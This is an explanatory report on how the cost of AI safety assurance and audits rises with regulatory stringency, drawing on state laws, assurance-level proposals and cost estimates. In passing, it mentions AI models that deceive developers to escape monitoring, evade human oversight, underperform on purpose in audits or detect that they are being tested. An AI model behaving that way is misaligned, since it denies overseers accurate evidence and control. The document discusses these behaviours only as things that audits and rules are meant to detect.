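# How the cost of AI safety assurance rises with the stringency required, and how regulators can set the level

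## What is bought and what is paid: assurance, stringency and compliance cost

Safety assurance is confidence, justified by evidence that others can check, that the risk from a system is below a stated level. Governments are deciding how much of it to require from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The requirements can be light, such as a published report on the developer's own tests, or heavy, such as outside inspectors with permanent access to the developer's models, computers and staff. Developers pay for most of this evidence, and users and regulators pay for some of it.

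A regulator who drafts such a rule needs to know how much each additional step in the required evidence of safety costs. If every step costs about the same, the total rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps. But if each step costs several times as much as the last, the cost of the strictest rules may be out of proportion to what they achieve, and it matters much more who has to meet them.

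### Making a system safe and showing that it is safe

Making a model safer is different from producing evidence of how safe it is, and a developer can do either without the other. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use levels of assurance to describe how confident the auditor is in a conclusion. An auditor could in principle conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. Software engineers have long known the same distinction. According to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, anyone who takes a quantitative approach to risk must state the required reliability as a number and then rigorously demonstrate that the software attains it. Suppliers do not usually provide that demonstration for software in the most critical roles.

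The cost of making a system safe depends on what is wrong with it, while the cost of showing that it is safe depends largely on how much doubt the rule allows. Even a developer with a faultless model has to pay the second cost, because outsiders cannot know that the model is faultless until someone has tested it. Nuclear construction gives some idea of the sums. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, cites estimates that the premium for quality control and quality assurance on ordinary components of nuclear plants is 23 percent of the cost of concrete and 41 percent of the cost of steel. Since these are commodity materials, much of the premium presumably pays for proof of quality.

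Spending on evidence also improves safety somewhat. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in the UK and the US tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Counting the whole test budget as the cost of evidence therefore overstates that cost somewhat.

A rule may require safety, assurance or both. A duty to encrypt a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) is a safety requirement, while a duty to commission an audit is an assurance requirement. A cap on risk, with outside assessors to judge whether it is met, combines the two.

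### What makes a rule strict

Stringency is how much a rule demands of those it covers. It has at least five dimensions, and a regulator can tighten one without changing the others.

The most obvious dimension is the level of risk the rule accepts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk each frontier company may incur, for example at 1 percent a month. A company that used its full allowance every month would run a risk of about 11 percent over a year. A rule can also set the level without giving a number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) names "as low as reasonably practicable" as the principle behind safety-assurance regulation in the UK. Under that principle, the accepted level of risk depends partly on how much it would cost to reduce the risk further.

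How strict the cap is and how confident a regulator must be that a company meets it are separate choices. A regulator might accept a few weeks of testing as proof that a company is under the 1 percent cap, or might insist on evidence that would convince someone who suspects the company of cheating. Brundage and colleagues divide this scale into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from a short audit of one system (AAL-1) to continuous verification designed to detect deception (AAL-4).

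Rules also differ in breadth. An audit may examine only whether criminals could misuse a model, or it may also examine unintended behaviour, theft of data and models, and social harms such as addiction. It may cover one product or the whole company, including models the company uses only internally.

Audit frequency matters because AI systems change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest reviewing slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, adding reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and using automated tools to continuously monitor how deployed systems behave.

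The last dimension is the checker's independence. The checker may be the developer's own staff, an auditor the developer picks and pays, or an auditor someone else pays. The proposal requires the last of these at AAL-3 and above.

Strictness has so many dimensions that it has no single scale. Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, list multidimensionality first among four conceptual obstacles to measurement. AI rules have the same problem, since it is not obvious whether a yearly audit of every risk is stricter than continuous monitoring of cyber risk alone. The AALs also bundle the dimensions, so an audit one level up lasts longer, goes deeper, covers more of the company and has stricter rules on independence. An analyst who knows only the prices of two levels cannot tell which of these changes accounts for the difference in price.

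### What compliance costs

Compliance cost, in the wide sense that a decision about a rule needs, is everything that people give up to meet the rule beyond what the developer would have done without it. What the developer would have done anyway is the baseline. If a company already hires outsiders to attack its models and look for weaknesses, a rule that demands exactly this adds no cost for that company. The main kinds of cost are:

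- Paperwork. The OECD (2014), in guidance for officials who estimate regulatory costs, calls this the administrative burden: the cost of supplying information, or of keeping it ready for inspection.
- Engineering changes, such as new safeguards or stronger security. These include staff time, equipment and the effort of working out what a new rule requires.
- Outside checks. The auditor's fee is the visible part. Auditors also need interviews with the developer's staff, secure places to run tests, and computing power.
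- Delay. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* gives the example of a rule that forbids developers to distribute the weights of their most advanced models for six months. No gain in efficiency makes six months shorter.
- Lost uses of the product. The same paper cites a finding that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store, and that consumer surplus in the app market (the value users get above what they pay) fell by about a third.
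- The regulator's own spending. An early version of a Californian bill on chatbots for minors would have set up a standards board at $7.5 million to $15 million a year.

The compliance costs that are easiest to count are not always the largest. A US federal environmental impact statement took 1,675 days on average and cost between $250,000 and $2 million, according to a 2014 government report that *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites. For a big project, a delay of more than four and a half years probably matters more than the price of the document. Lost uses of AI are even harder to count because they don't appear in any compliance budget. In the theoretical model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), audits and fines raise investment in safety but reduce the profits from adopting language models, so they might slow adoption.

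Analysts can also overstate costs. A fee that a regulator charges to recover its expenses moves a cost from government to industry without adding to it, so the OECD treats fees as transfers. The OECD guidance also warns against counting the cost of capital twice. The capital a firm ties up in compliance can be valued at the cost of financing it or at its opportunity cost, which is the return the money would have earned in its best alternative use. Adding the two together counts the same cost twice.

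### Total, average and marginal cost

The table below uses invented figures for a rule with four levels. Each level lowers the maximum yearly chance of a serious accident that a developer is allowed, and all four require the same confidence in the evidence. Without the rule, the yearly chance is 1 in 10.

| Level (invented) | Permitted yearly risk | Requirements in force | Total cost, $ million a year | Average cost per level | Marginal cost of this level |
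|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 in 10 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 5 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 35 | 14 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 45 | 18 | 4.5 | 4 |

Total cost is the yearly bill at a given level. Average cost is that bill divided by the number of levels. Marginal cost is the increase in the bill over the level below, so for level 3 it is 14 − 4 = 10. Total cost rises down the table, while marginal cost stays flat, then rises sharply, then falls.

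A regulator at level 2 who estimated the cost of the next step from the average cost per step so far would expect to impose $2 million but would actually impose $10 million. Average and marginal cost are easy to confuse because they come in the same unit. The Ecofiscal Commission's *Comparing Stringency of Carbon Pricing Policies* makes this point about carbon costs, where both are in dollars per tonne. The choice of level depends on marginal cost, because the standard economic rule is to raise stringency until the marginal cost of a further step equals its marginal benefit.

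The cost curve shows the total cost, C(n), of reaching each required level n. The marginal cost of level n is C(n) − C(n−1). The curve is convex, or bends upwards, where this difference grows as n grows. The invented curve bends upwards at level 3 and flattens at level 4.

A fixed cost could explain that shape. Suppose level 3 requires a secure facility where outside auditors can examine the model, and the facility costs $6 million a year however many tests they run. The developer takes on this whole cost at level 3, so the curve jumps there. At level 4 the auditors use the same facility, and the developer pays only for the additional work. Moving from level 3 to level 4 is therefore fairly cheap, while a regulator who stops at level 2 spares the developer the largest single expense. Real audits may have a similar cost structure. Brundage and colleagues expect that companies could spread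 early spending on infrastructure over later audits.

### The unit on the horizontal axis

Each level in the table divides the permitted risk by ten, so each marginal cost is the cost of a tenfold reduction in permitted risk. The same invented data look quite different in other units.

| Step (invented, $ million) | Per added requirement | Per factor of ten in risk | Per percentage point of risk removed |
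|---|---|---|---|
| To level 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.22 |
| To level 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.2 |
| To level 3 | 0.4 | 10 | 111 |
| To level 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 444 |

Cost rises in a straight line with the number of requirements, but plotted against the risk removed, it forms a curve that ends almost vertical. The last step costs the most per unit of risk removed, although it costs less than the step before it for each tenfold reduction in risk.

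Suppose each tenfold reduction in risk costs the same amount, k. Reducing the risk from r₀ to r then costs k · log₁₀(r₀/r). The marginal cost per unit of absolute risk removed is k/(r · ln 10), which grows tenfold whenever r falls tenfold. One analyst can therefore describe costs as constant and another can describe the same costs as rising steeply, because the first measures cost per tenfold reduction and the second measures cost per unit of absolute risk removed.

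The number of requirements is the weakest of the three units, since a drafter can split one requirement into three without changing what developers do. Factors of ten are suited to questions about engineering difficulty. Absolute risk is the right unit to compare with benefits, because expected harm falls in proportion to it.

Engineers who run large online services measure reliability in "nines". Adding one nine, such as going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company manages such services, puts the cost of an incremental improvement at up to 100 times that of the previous one. If the increment is one nine, the cost per unit of absolute risk removed rises by up to 1,000 times, because each nine removes a tenth as much risk as the one before. Google bases the figure on experience, so it is a rule of thumb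 and weak evidence about AI. The value of each nine also shrinks. For a service with $1 million in revenue, the chapter values going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent at $900, and by the same arithmetic the next nine is worth $90.

### Why marginal cost should rise, and what the argument assumes

The usual argument for rising marginal cost is that a developer who has to reduce risk takes the cheapest measure first, then the next cheapest, and so pays more for each further reduction. The Cato Institute's *Beyond the Low-Hanging Fruit* discusses American air and water standards in these terms, with marginal costs rising while marginal benefits fall.

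Climate economists have drawn many curves on this principle and have argued about them for decades. The US National Research Council's *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011), a workshop summary, describes how analysts estimate what each measure costs and how much it cuts emissions, then stack the measures from cheapest to most expensive. The curve rises because the analyst has sorted the measures by cost. It describes the costs that firms will actually face only if three premises hold.

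One premise is that measures have a definite rank. Jayant Sathaye of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told the workshop that the order can change greatly once analysts count benefits other than saved energy, citing the US steel industry as an example. Stronger security for model weights is hard to rank for the same reason, since it guards against both theft and tampering and its position depends on which risks the analyst counts. The time a measure takes to put in place complicates the ranking further. *Long-Term Mitigation Strategies and Marginal Abatement Cost Curves*, a study of Brazil, finds that misreading such curves and concentrating on near-term targets would lead to too little investment in measures that are expensive and slow to put in place. The highest grades of AI audit may be measures of this kind. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4 infeasible today and want research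 and pilots to begin now, but a developer who went strictly by price would leave them until last.

The argument also assumes that measures are independent. Mark Jaccard of Simon Fraser University objected at the workshop that cost curves leave out the interaction between efficient light bulbs and better building shells. *Marginal abatement cost curves* (Kesicki and Ekins, 2012) also lists double counting and inconsistent baselines as faults. In AI, assuming independence could make the sorted curve either too flat or too steep. Two filters trained on the same examples of dangerous requests will probably miss many of the same requests, so the second adds less than a separate test of it would suggest, and the true curve is steeper than the sorted one. Secure access for auditors makes every later test cheaper, so the true curve is flatter.

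Finally, the developer must know the measures and their costs in advance. Sathaye noted that the curves are fixed while real costs fall over time, as they did for gas furnaces and commercial air conditioning. He also estimated that a curve accounting for all the obstacles to adoption would show only about 45 percent of the savings. AI developers know their options less well than furnace makers did, and those options may change quickly. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* describes a possible future in which AI lowers the cost of every level of assurance. If someone discovers a cheap measure after the expensive ones are in place, marginal cost falls at that point.

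Even where all three premises hold, the developer has to be free to choose which measures to use. A performance-based rule sets a result and leaves the method open, so firms can start with the cheapest measures. A prescriptive rule names the measures, so if its drafters put an expensive measure in level 1 and a cheap one in level 2, marginal cost falls from the first level to the second.

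## Listing the levels of assurance a rule can require

To find out what the next level of assurance costs, a regulator first needs a list of levels. Legislators have written the lower ones into law, and companies and researchers have proposed stricter ones. The unit of stringency here is one step up a ranked list of these levels, which is cruder than a tenfold cut in risk because nobody has measured how big the steps are.

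### Publishing and reporting

The lightest level requires developers to disclose what they do about risk. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes much the same duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

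A similar Illinois law, SB 315, gives an idea of how much disclosure is involved. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers also send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

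The Illinois definition of a reportable incident is fairly narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen by a foreign spy agency would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The main exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, provided the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

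Neither the Illinois act nor California's law sets a maximum level of risk. Under both, the developer chooses its own thresholds and mitigations, and the state can penalise it for breaking its promises or making false statements. A company that promises little can therefore comply by doing little, although it must make those promises publicly.

### Testing and mitigation as duties

The EU's AI Act goes further for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Developers must test these models, including with adversarial tests that try to make them misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duties to test and mitigate apply regardless of what a developer has promised, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to carry out the tests promised in its own framework.

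The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signatories decide in advance which risks they will accept. For each model, they send the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. They are also expected to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The AI Office can question the report and act against the developer later, but the developer does not need its permission to launch.

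The American and European duties overlap a good deal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's law and the EU Act, and uses "systemic risks" for the risks that either law addresses. A company that complies with the EU rules already does much of what California requires.

### A yearly audit by outsiders

The two levels described so far rely mainly on what developers report about themselves. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which California and New York do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins considers the audit the Illinois act's most significant departure from the other two state laws in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

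The duties in the Illinois statute start at different times:

- On January 1, 2027, the act takes effect. Large frontier developers must from then on have a disclosure statement on file and pay a fee. The duties to publish model reports and to report incidents have no later start date of their own.
- On January 1, 2028, the duty to write, publish and follow a framework begins.
- The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028 as well, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

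The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A developer that skips the audit faces a maximum penalty, set by the Illinois General Assembly, of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

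This audit provides less than full safety assurance because the auditor checks compliance with the act, which sets no maximum risk. An auditor could truthfully give a clean report to a company with a weak framework. Outsiders would learn that the company follows its own rules, but they would learn that its risk is below a stated level only if the framework commits the company to one.

Illinois is therefore stricter than the EU about who checks and more lenient about what developers must achieve. Ranking it higher assumes that independent checking matters more than the standard developers must meet. A regulator who wanted both independent checking and the stricter standard would have to combine the two laws.

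### Permission before training or deployment

Under all of these laws, the developer decides when to train and launch a model. A stricter approval rule would forbid the developer to proceed until the evidence is good enough. Weak evidence would then keep the model off the market, whereas under the Illinois act it leads to a critical audit report.

The evidence would probably take the form of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines this as a report that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. The developer has to state a conclusion about risk and show how its test results support it, which makes gaps easier for a reviewer to find than if the developer published the results alone.

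OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes applying the idea to training as well as deployment. It argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

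*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says the guidelines call for several senior managers to review the case, each with the power to veto the run. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should keep tamper-proof records of what their AI agents do and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. It also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment.

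By November OpenAI had put part of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The reviewers it names are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The process is strict about timing and evidence but weak on independence, since no outsider has a veto.

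Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlines principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), developers would have to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, and the government could block models it considers unsafe. State agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Outside evaluators would also have the same kind of access as employees.

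Amodei's plan also includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successors. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) describes this as time for safety testing and better security. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own models. How much assurance a wait adds depends on what the developer and its evaluators do during it, because waiting produces no evidence by itself.

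OpenAI proposed its own industry-wide limits on the day Amodei published his principles. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

None of these proposals is law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would be stricter than anything on this list, but it is not a level of assurance, because no developer could get permission,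 whatever evidence it provided.

### Four grades of audit

"An independent audit" can mean that auditors spend a few weeks with a model or that they work inside the company permanently. The Illinois statute does not specify how long the audit must last or whether the auditor must test a model. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels are much more specific. The table lists each level's main features and its readiness as they judged it in January 2026. Each level includes the access that auditors get at the levels below it.

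| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Stated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its programming interface; a little internal information | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attempts to break safeguards; interviews about governance | Achievable now; early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; safety cases; samples of training logs; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; checking for deliberate underperformance; comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026 |
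| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen; a search for undisclosed training | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections of sites | Verification of the hardware itself; separate audit teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

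The two latest dates assume that significant investment begins soon. AAL-2 also depends on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

At each higher level, the auditor mainly takes less on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor largely believes what the company says. Standard tests would reveal a model that readily writes working attack code, but they could miss a capability that takes skill to bring out. The auditor also would not notice a system the company had not disclosed. The auditor's conclusion applies to one system for a short time.

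An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor reruns some of the company's tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. These checks can reveal that the company was sloppy or reported only its favourable results. The auditor still works from samples and assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

AAL-3 audits cover all of the company's activities without sampling, and auditors track its use of computing power closely enough to find major undisclosed training runs. Brundage and colleagues expect this to catch most concealment. But they think someone who expected the company to cheat whenever it could would still not rely on the result when the stakes were very high, because the company could have compromised the monitoring equipment.

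AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even that person. Auditors would take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and several unrelated teams would independently check the same claims. This approach is modeled on arms control. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 may be necessary to verify an agreement between the US and China on AI safety standards, and perhaps for domestic rules if AI capabilities advance far enough. Even AAL-4 would not catch an entirely new method of evasion.

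The Illinois audit does not fit clearly on this scale. It covers the company's internal controls, which an AAL-1 auditor examines only as they apply to one system, but an auditor could apparently complete it without the capability tests that AAL-1 includes. Embedded evaluators are also hard to place. According to InfoCom, Anthropic already works with evaluators who have access inside the company. The higher levels include such access, but AAL-3 also requires continuous monitoring and accounting for computing power.

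### Security levels for model weights

For the theft of model weights there is a separate scale. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* and defined each by the attacker that the developer's defences should probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional criminals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once.
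- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disloyal employee.
- SL4: routine operations by the world's leading cyber powers.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those states.

These levels describe how secure a system is, while the AALs describe confidence in a finding, so a regulator who requires a security level also has to choose how strong the evidence for it must be.

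RAND expected the highest level to require years of work and help from national security agencies. Developers are still strengthening their defences. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, partly to protect the weights better. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and that there are probably more cases the public does not know about. The Illinois act requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties", but it does not specify how capable an attacker their security must withstand.

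### A ranking has no distances

The AALs and the RAND levels are ordinal scales, so they rank levels without measuring the distance between them. The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 may not be the same size as the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2, so a jump in cost between two levels does not by itself show that the cost curve is convex.

Suppose audits at three successive levels cost $1 million, $2 million and $6 million. The second level adds $1 million and the third adds $4 million, so the cost curve seems to bend sharply upwards at the last level. Now suppose the audits were found to miss a serious problem one time in 2, one time in 4 and one time in 64. These rates correspond to one, two and six halvings of the chance of a miss, so each halving costs $1 million. Plotted against halvings, cost rises in a straight line, and the bend appeared only because numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 spaced them evenly.

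The error can go the other way. If the strictest audit missed a problem one time in 5, the last step would cost $4 million and achieve only about a third of a halving in the miss rate, or roughly $12 million per halving. The true cost curve would then be much steeper than one based on the level numbers.

The descriptions of the AALs give some reason to think that the higher steps add more confidence than the lower ones. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 mostly means more time, more documents and more tests. At AAL-3, the assessment covers the whole company instead of samples and takes years instead of months, and AAL-4 no longer assumes that the equipment can be trusted. If so, the higher steps would cost more even if the cost of each unit of confidence stayed the same. But this is only an impression, and Brundage and colleagues publish no miss rates that could confirm it.

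A regulator choosing between AAL-1 and AAL-2 can compare the extra cost with the extra benefit without knowing how far apart the two levels are on any scale. The distances between levels matter when an analyst uses the costs of the lower levels to predict the cost of a higher one, or claims that costs rise steeply in general.

### Levels that nobody can reach yet

AAL-4 has no price yet, because no auditor can deliver it. No one can yet produce a safety case for a frontier model as rigorous as one for a nuclear plant, either. Cost estimates for such levels are guesses at what they would cost once the methods exist. Funders can already pay for research into those methods, and Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and frontier companies to do so.

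A company that pays for research may get nothing, unlike one that pays for an AAL-1 audit. Suppose a research programme costs $20 million a year and has the same chance of success every year. If that chance is 50 percent, the programme will take two years and cost $40 million on average. At 10 percent, it will take ten years and cost $200 million. These figures are also invented, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on a probability nobody knows. Every developer can use the results, so charging the whole research budget to each company would count it several times.

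A rule that required a level no one can yet reach would in effect ban the activity until the research succeeded. Most of its cost would be the training runs and products that developers had to give up, so the eventual audit fee would be a poor measure of it. To move towards AAL-3 without such a ban, a regulator could require leading developers to take part in AAL-3 pilots, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a next step. A pilot has a fixed scope and an end date, so developers and auditors can price it.

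## Pricing the levels that exist today

Some levels of assurance are close enough to current practice that an analyst can price them from the bottom up. The analyst lists the work a level requires, multiplies each quantity by its price, and subtracts what the developer would have spent without the rule. For one developer in one year, the cost is

C = h·w + K + F + S + G − B

where the terms are:

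- h·w: the hours that the developer's own staff spend (h), times the cost of an hour (w).
- K: computing power for tests.
- F: fees for outside evaluators and auditors.
- S: extra spending on security.
- G: the running cost of extra safeguards, such as filters that screen users' requests.
- B: the baseline.

The unit of stringency is again one step up the list of levels.

The following invented figures illustrate costs other than staff salaries. Suppose evaluators set a model 500 tasks, let it try each one 20 times, and spend $20 on computing per attempt. One round of tests costs $200,000, and testing five versions of the model in a year costs $1 million. The cost of studies with human participants is mostly labour. Sixty volunteers who each spend 160 hours in a laboratory at $40 an hour cost $384,000, excluding the cost of the laboratory. Safeguards can cost far more than either, because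 they run on every request. If a developer spends $5 billion a year on running its models and a filter adds 1 percent to that, the filter costs $50 million a year.

Most official estimates of the cost of AI rules count only hours and wages. Many also concern ordinary businesses that use AI or handle personal data, and readers easily mistake them for estimates of a frontier developer's costs.

### California's estimates for ordinary businesses

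*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), published by California's privacy regulator, gives unusually detailed calculations of the cost of draft rules under the state's privacy law. The rules required risk assessments, yearly cybersecurity audits, and notices and opt-outs for people subject to automated decisions. They applied to businesses with revenue above about $28 million and to smaller ones that trade heavily in personal data, whether or not they had any connection to frontier AI. The economists counted 52,326 such businesses.

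For the risk assessment, they allowed 120 hours per business in the first year, after talking to people in the industry. They priced an hour at $56.40, the simple average of the wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61). The result is $6,768 per business. They did not know how many businesses would have to do an assessment, so they tried a quarter, half and all of them, and got totals of $89 million, $177 million and $354 million. Their main estimate, $207 million, is the average of the three.

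A full risk assessment takes much longer than 120 hours. Behnke and colleagues note that it typically occupies several employees for months, but they counted only the organising and record-keeping that the new rules added, because they reasoned that existing law already required most of the work. The $6,768 figure is therefore not the price of an AI risk assessment, since it covers only a small part of the work and applies to a different kind of company.

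The wage is also low because it leaves out benefits, equipment and other expenses. The economists covered these for the regulator's own staff by multiplying salaries by 1.75. The same multiplier would raise the cost per business to $11,844.

The estimate for automated decisions is rougher. The economists assumed that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day on compliance for 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, that comes to between $21,874 and $32,810 per business. They say they based the hours on their own understanding of what the rules add.

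For the cybersecurity audit, they varied both the hours and the rate with the size of the business:

| Annual revenue | Likely auditor | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost of first audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | Own staff | 750 | $75 | $56,250 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Small specialist firm | 1,000 | $150 | $150,000 |
| Over $1 billion | Established audit firm | 1,250 | $290 | $362,500 |

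The audit costs the largest businesses more than six times as much as the smallest, although it takes them only 1.7 times as many hours. Most of the difference comes from the hourly rate, so a cost estimate for a frontier developer depends heavily on whose time the analyst thinks the developer will pay for.

The whole package of proposed rules came to $3.5 billion in the first year. Behnke and colleagues also estimated that a lighter package would have cost about 31 percent less and a stricter one 83 percent more. The increase from the proposed rules to the stricter package is therefore 2.7 times as large as the increase from the lighter package to the proposed rules. Some of that larger increase comes from regulating more businesses, because the stricter package also had wider coverage. The totals don't show how much, so they can't confirm that the cost curve is as convex as it looks.

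The economists expected the regulator to use only half of one analyst's time to read the results from more than 77,000 submissions a year, which is less than a minute for each. In that time, the analyst could confirm that a document had arrived but not judge its contents.

### How the estimate halved

The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its rules in May 2025 and later adopted the narrower text without further changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The July draft of the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) put the ten-year cost at $4.835 billion, down from $9.725 billion. First-year costs fell by a larger share, 64 percent, according to the National Law Review (2025).

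Part of the saving is real, because the regulator dropped some duties, such as reporting the audit to the board of directors, and gave businesses longer to complete their first audit. But several of the numbers behind the new total are the regulator's own judgements. Citing its "knowledge and expertise", it cut its estimates of the hours needed for an audit by 25 percent and for a risk assessment by 10 percent. On the same basis, it estimated that only 10 percent of businesses, or 5,233, would have to follow the narrower rules on automated decisions.

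The California Privacy Protection Agency also changed the baseline for its cost estimate. The 2024 estimate applied a 30 percent discount to the audit cost only for businesses that already used a recognised security framework. In 2025, the agency applied the discount to every business, on the grounds that existing law already requires reasonable security. This lowered the estimate without changing what any business had to do. For a small business with no framework, the shorter hours and the discount together cut the estimated cost of the first audit from $56,250 to about $29,500.

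Audits account for 71 percent of the revised ten-year total and risk assessments for 13 percent. Even among ordinary businesses, independent audits therefore cost several times as much as self-assessment, although the self-assessment estimate leaves out most of the work.

### Estimates for frontier developers

In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed a reporting rule for the most capable models. It would require companies to notify the bureau every quarter if they planned a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations or acquired a computing cluster above a certain size (Federal Register, 2024). They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about security, ownership of model weights and the results of adversarial tests.

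The bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all companies and expected zero to 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. It gave no wage or dollar total. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) divides the hours by 15 to get 333 per company. With only five companies, the figure would be 1,000 hours each.

Rinehart reports that three business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the bureau its figure was far too low. He also cites an estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company from Peko Wan, who heads a firm that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Her estimate is weak evidence because her firm is not a frontier developer. At $300 an hour, it equals about 1,900 to 2,700 hours, roughly six to eight times the figure of 333.

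The published figures for California's SB 53 cover what the state would spend. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a fiscal analysis for legislators, estimated that the bill would cost the state's Department of Justice $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. It gives no cost for developers. The department has since asked for $4.3 million in one-time and continuing funds, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*.

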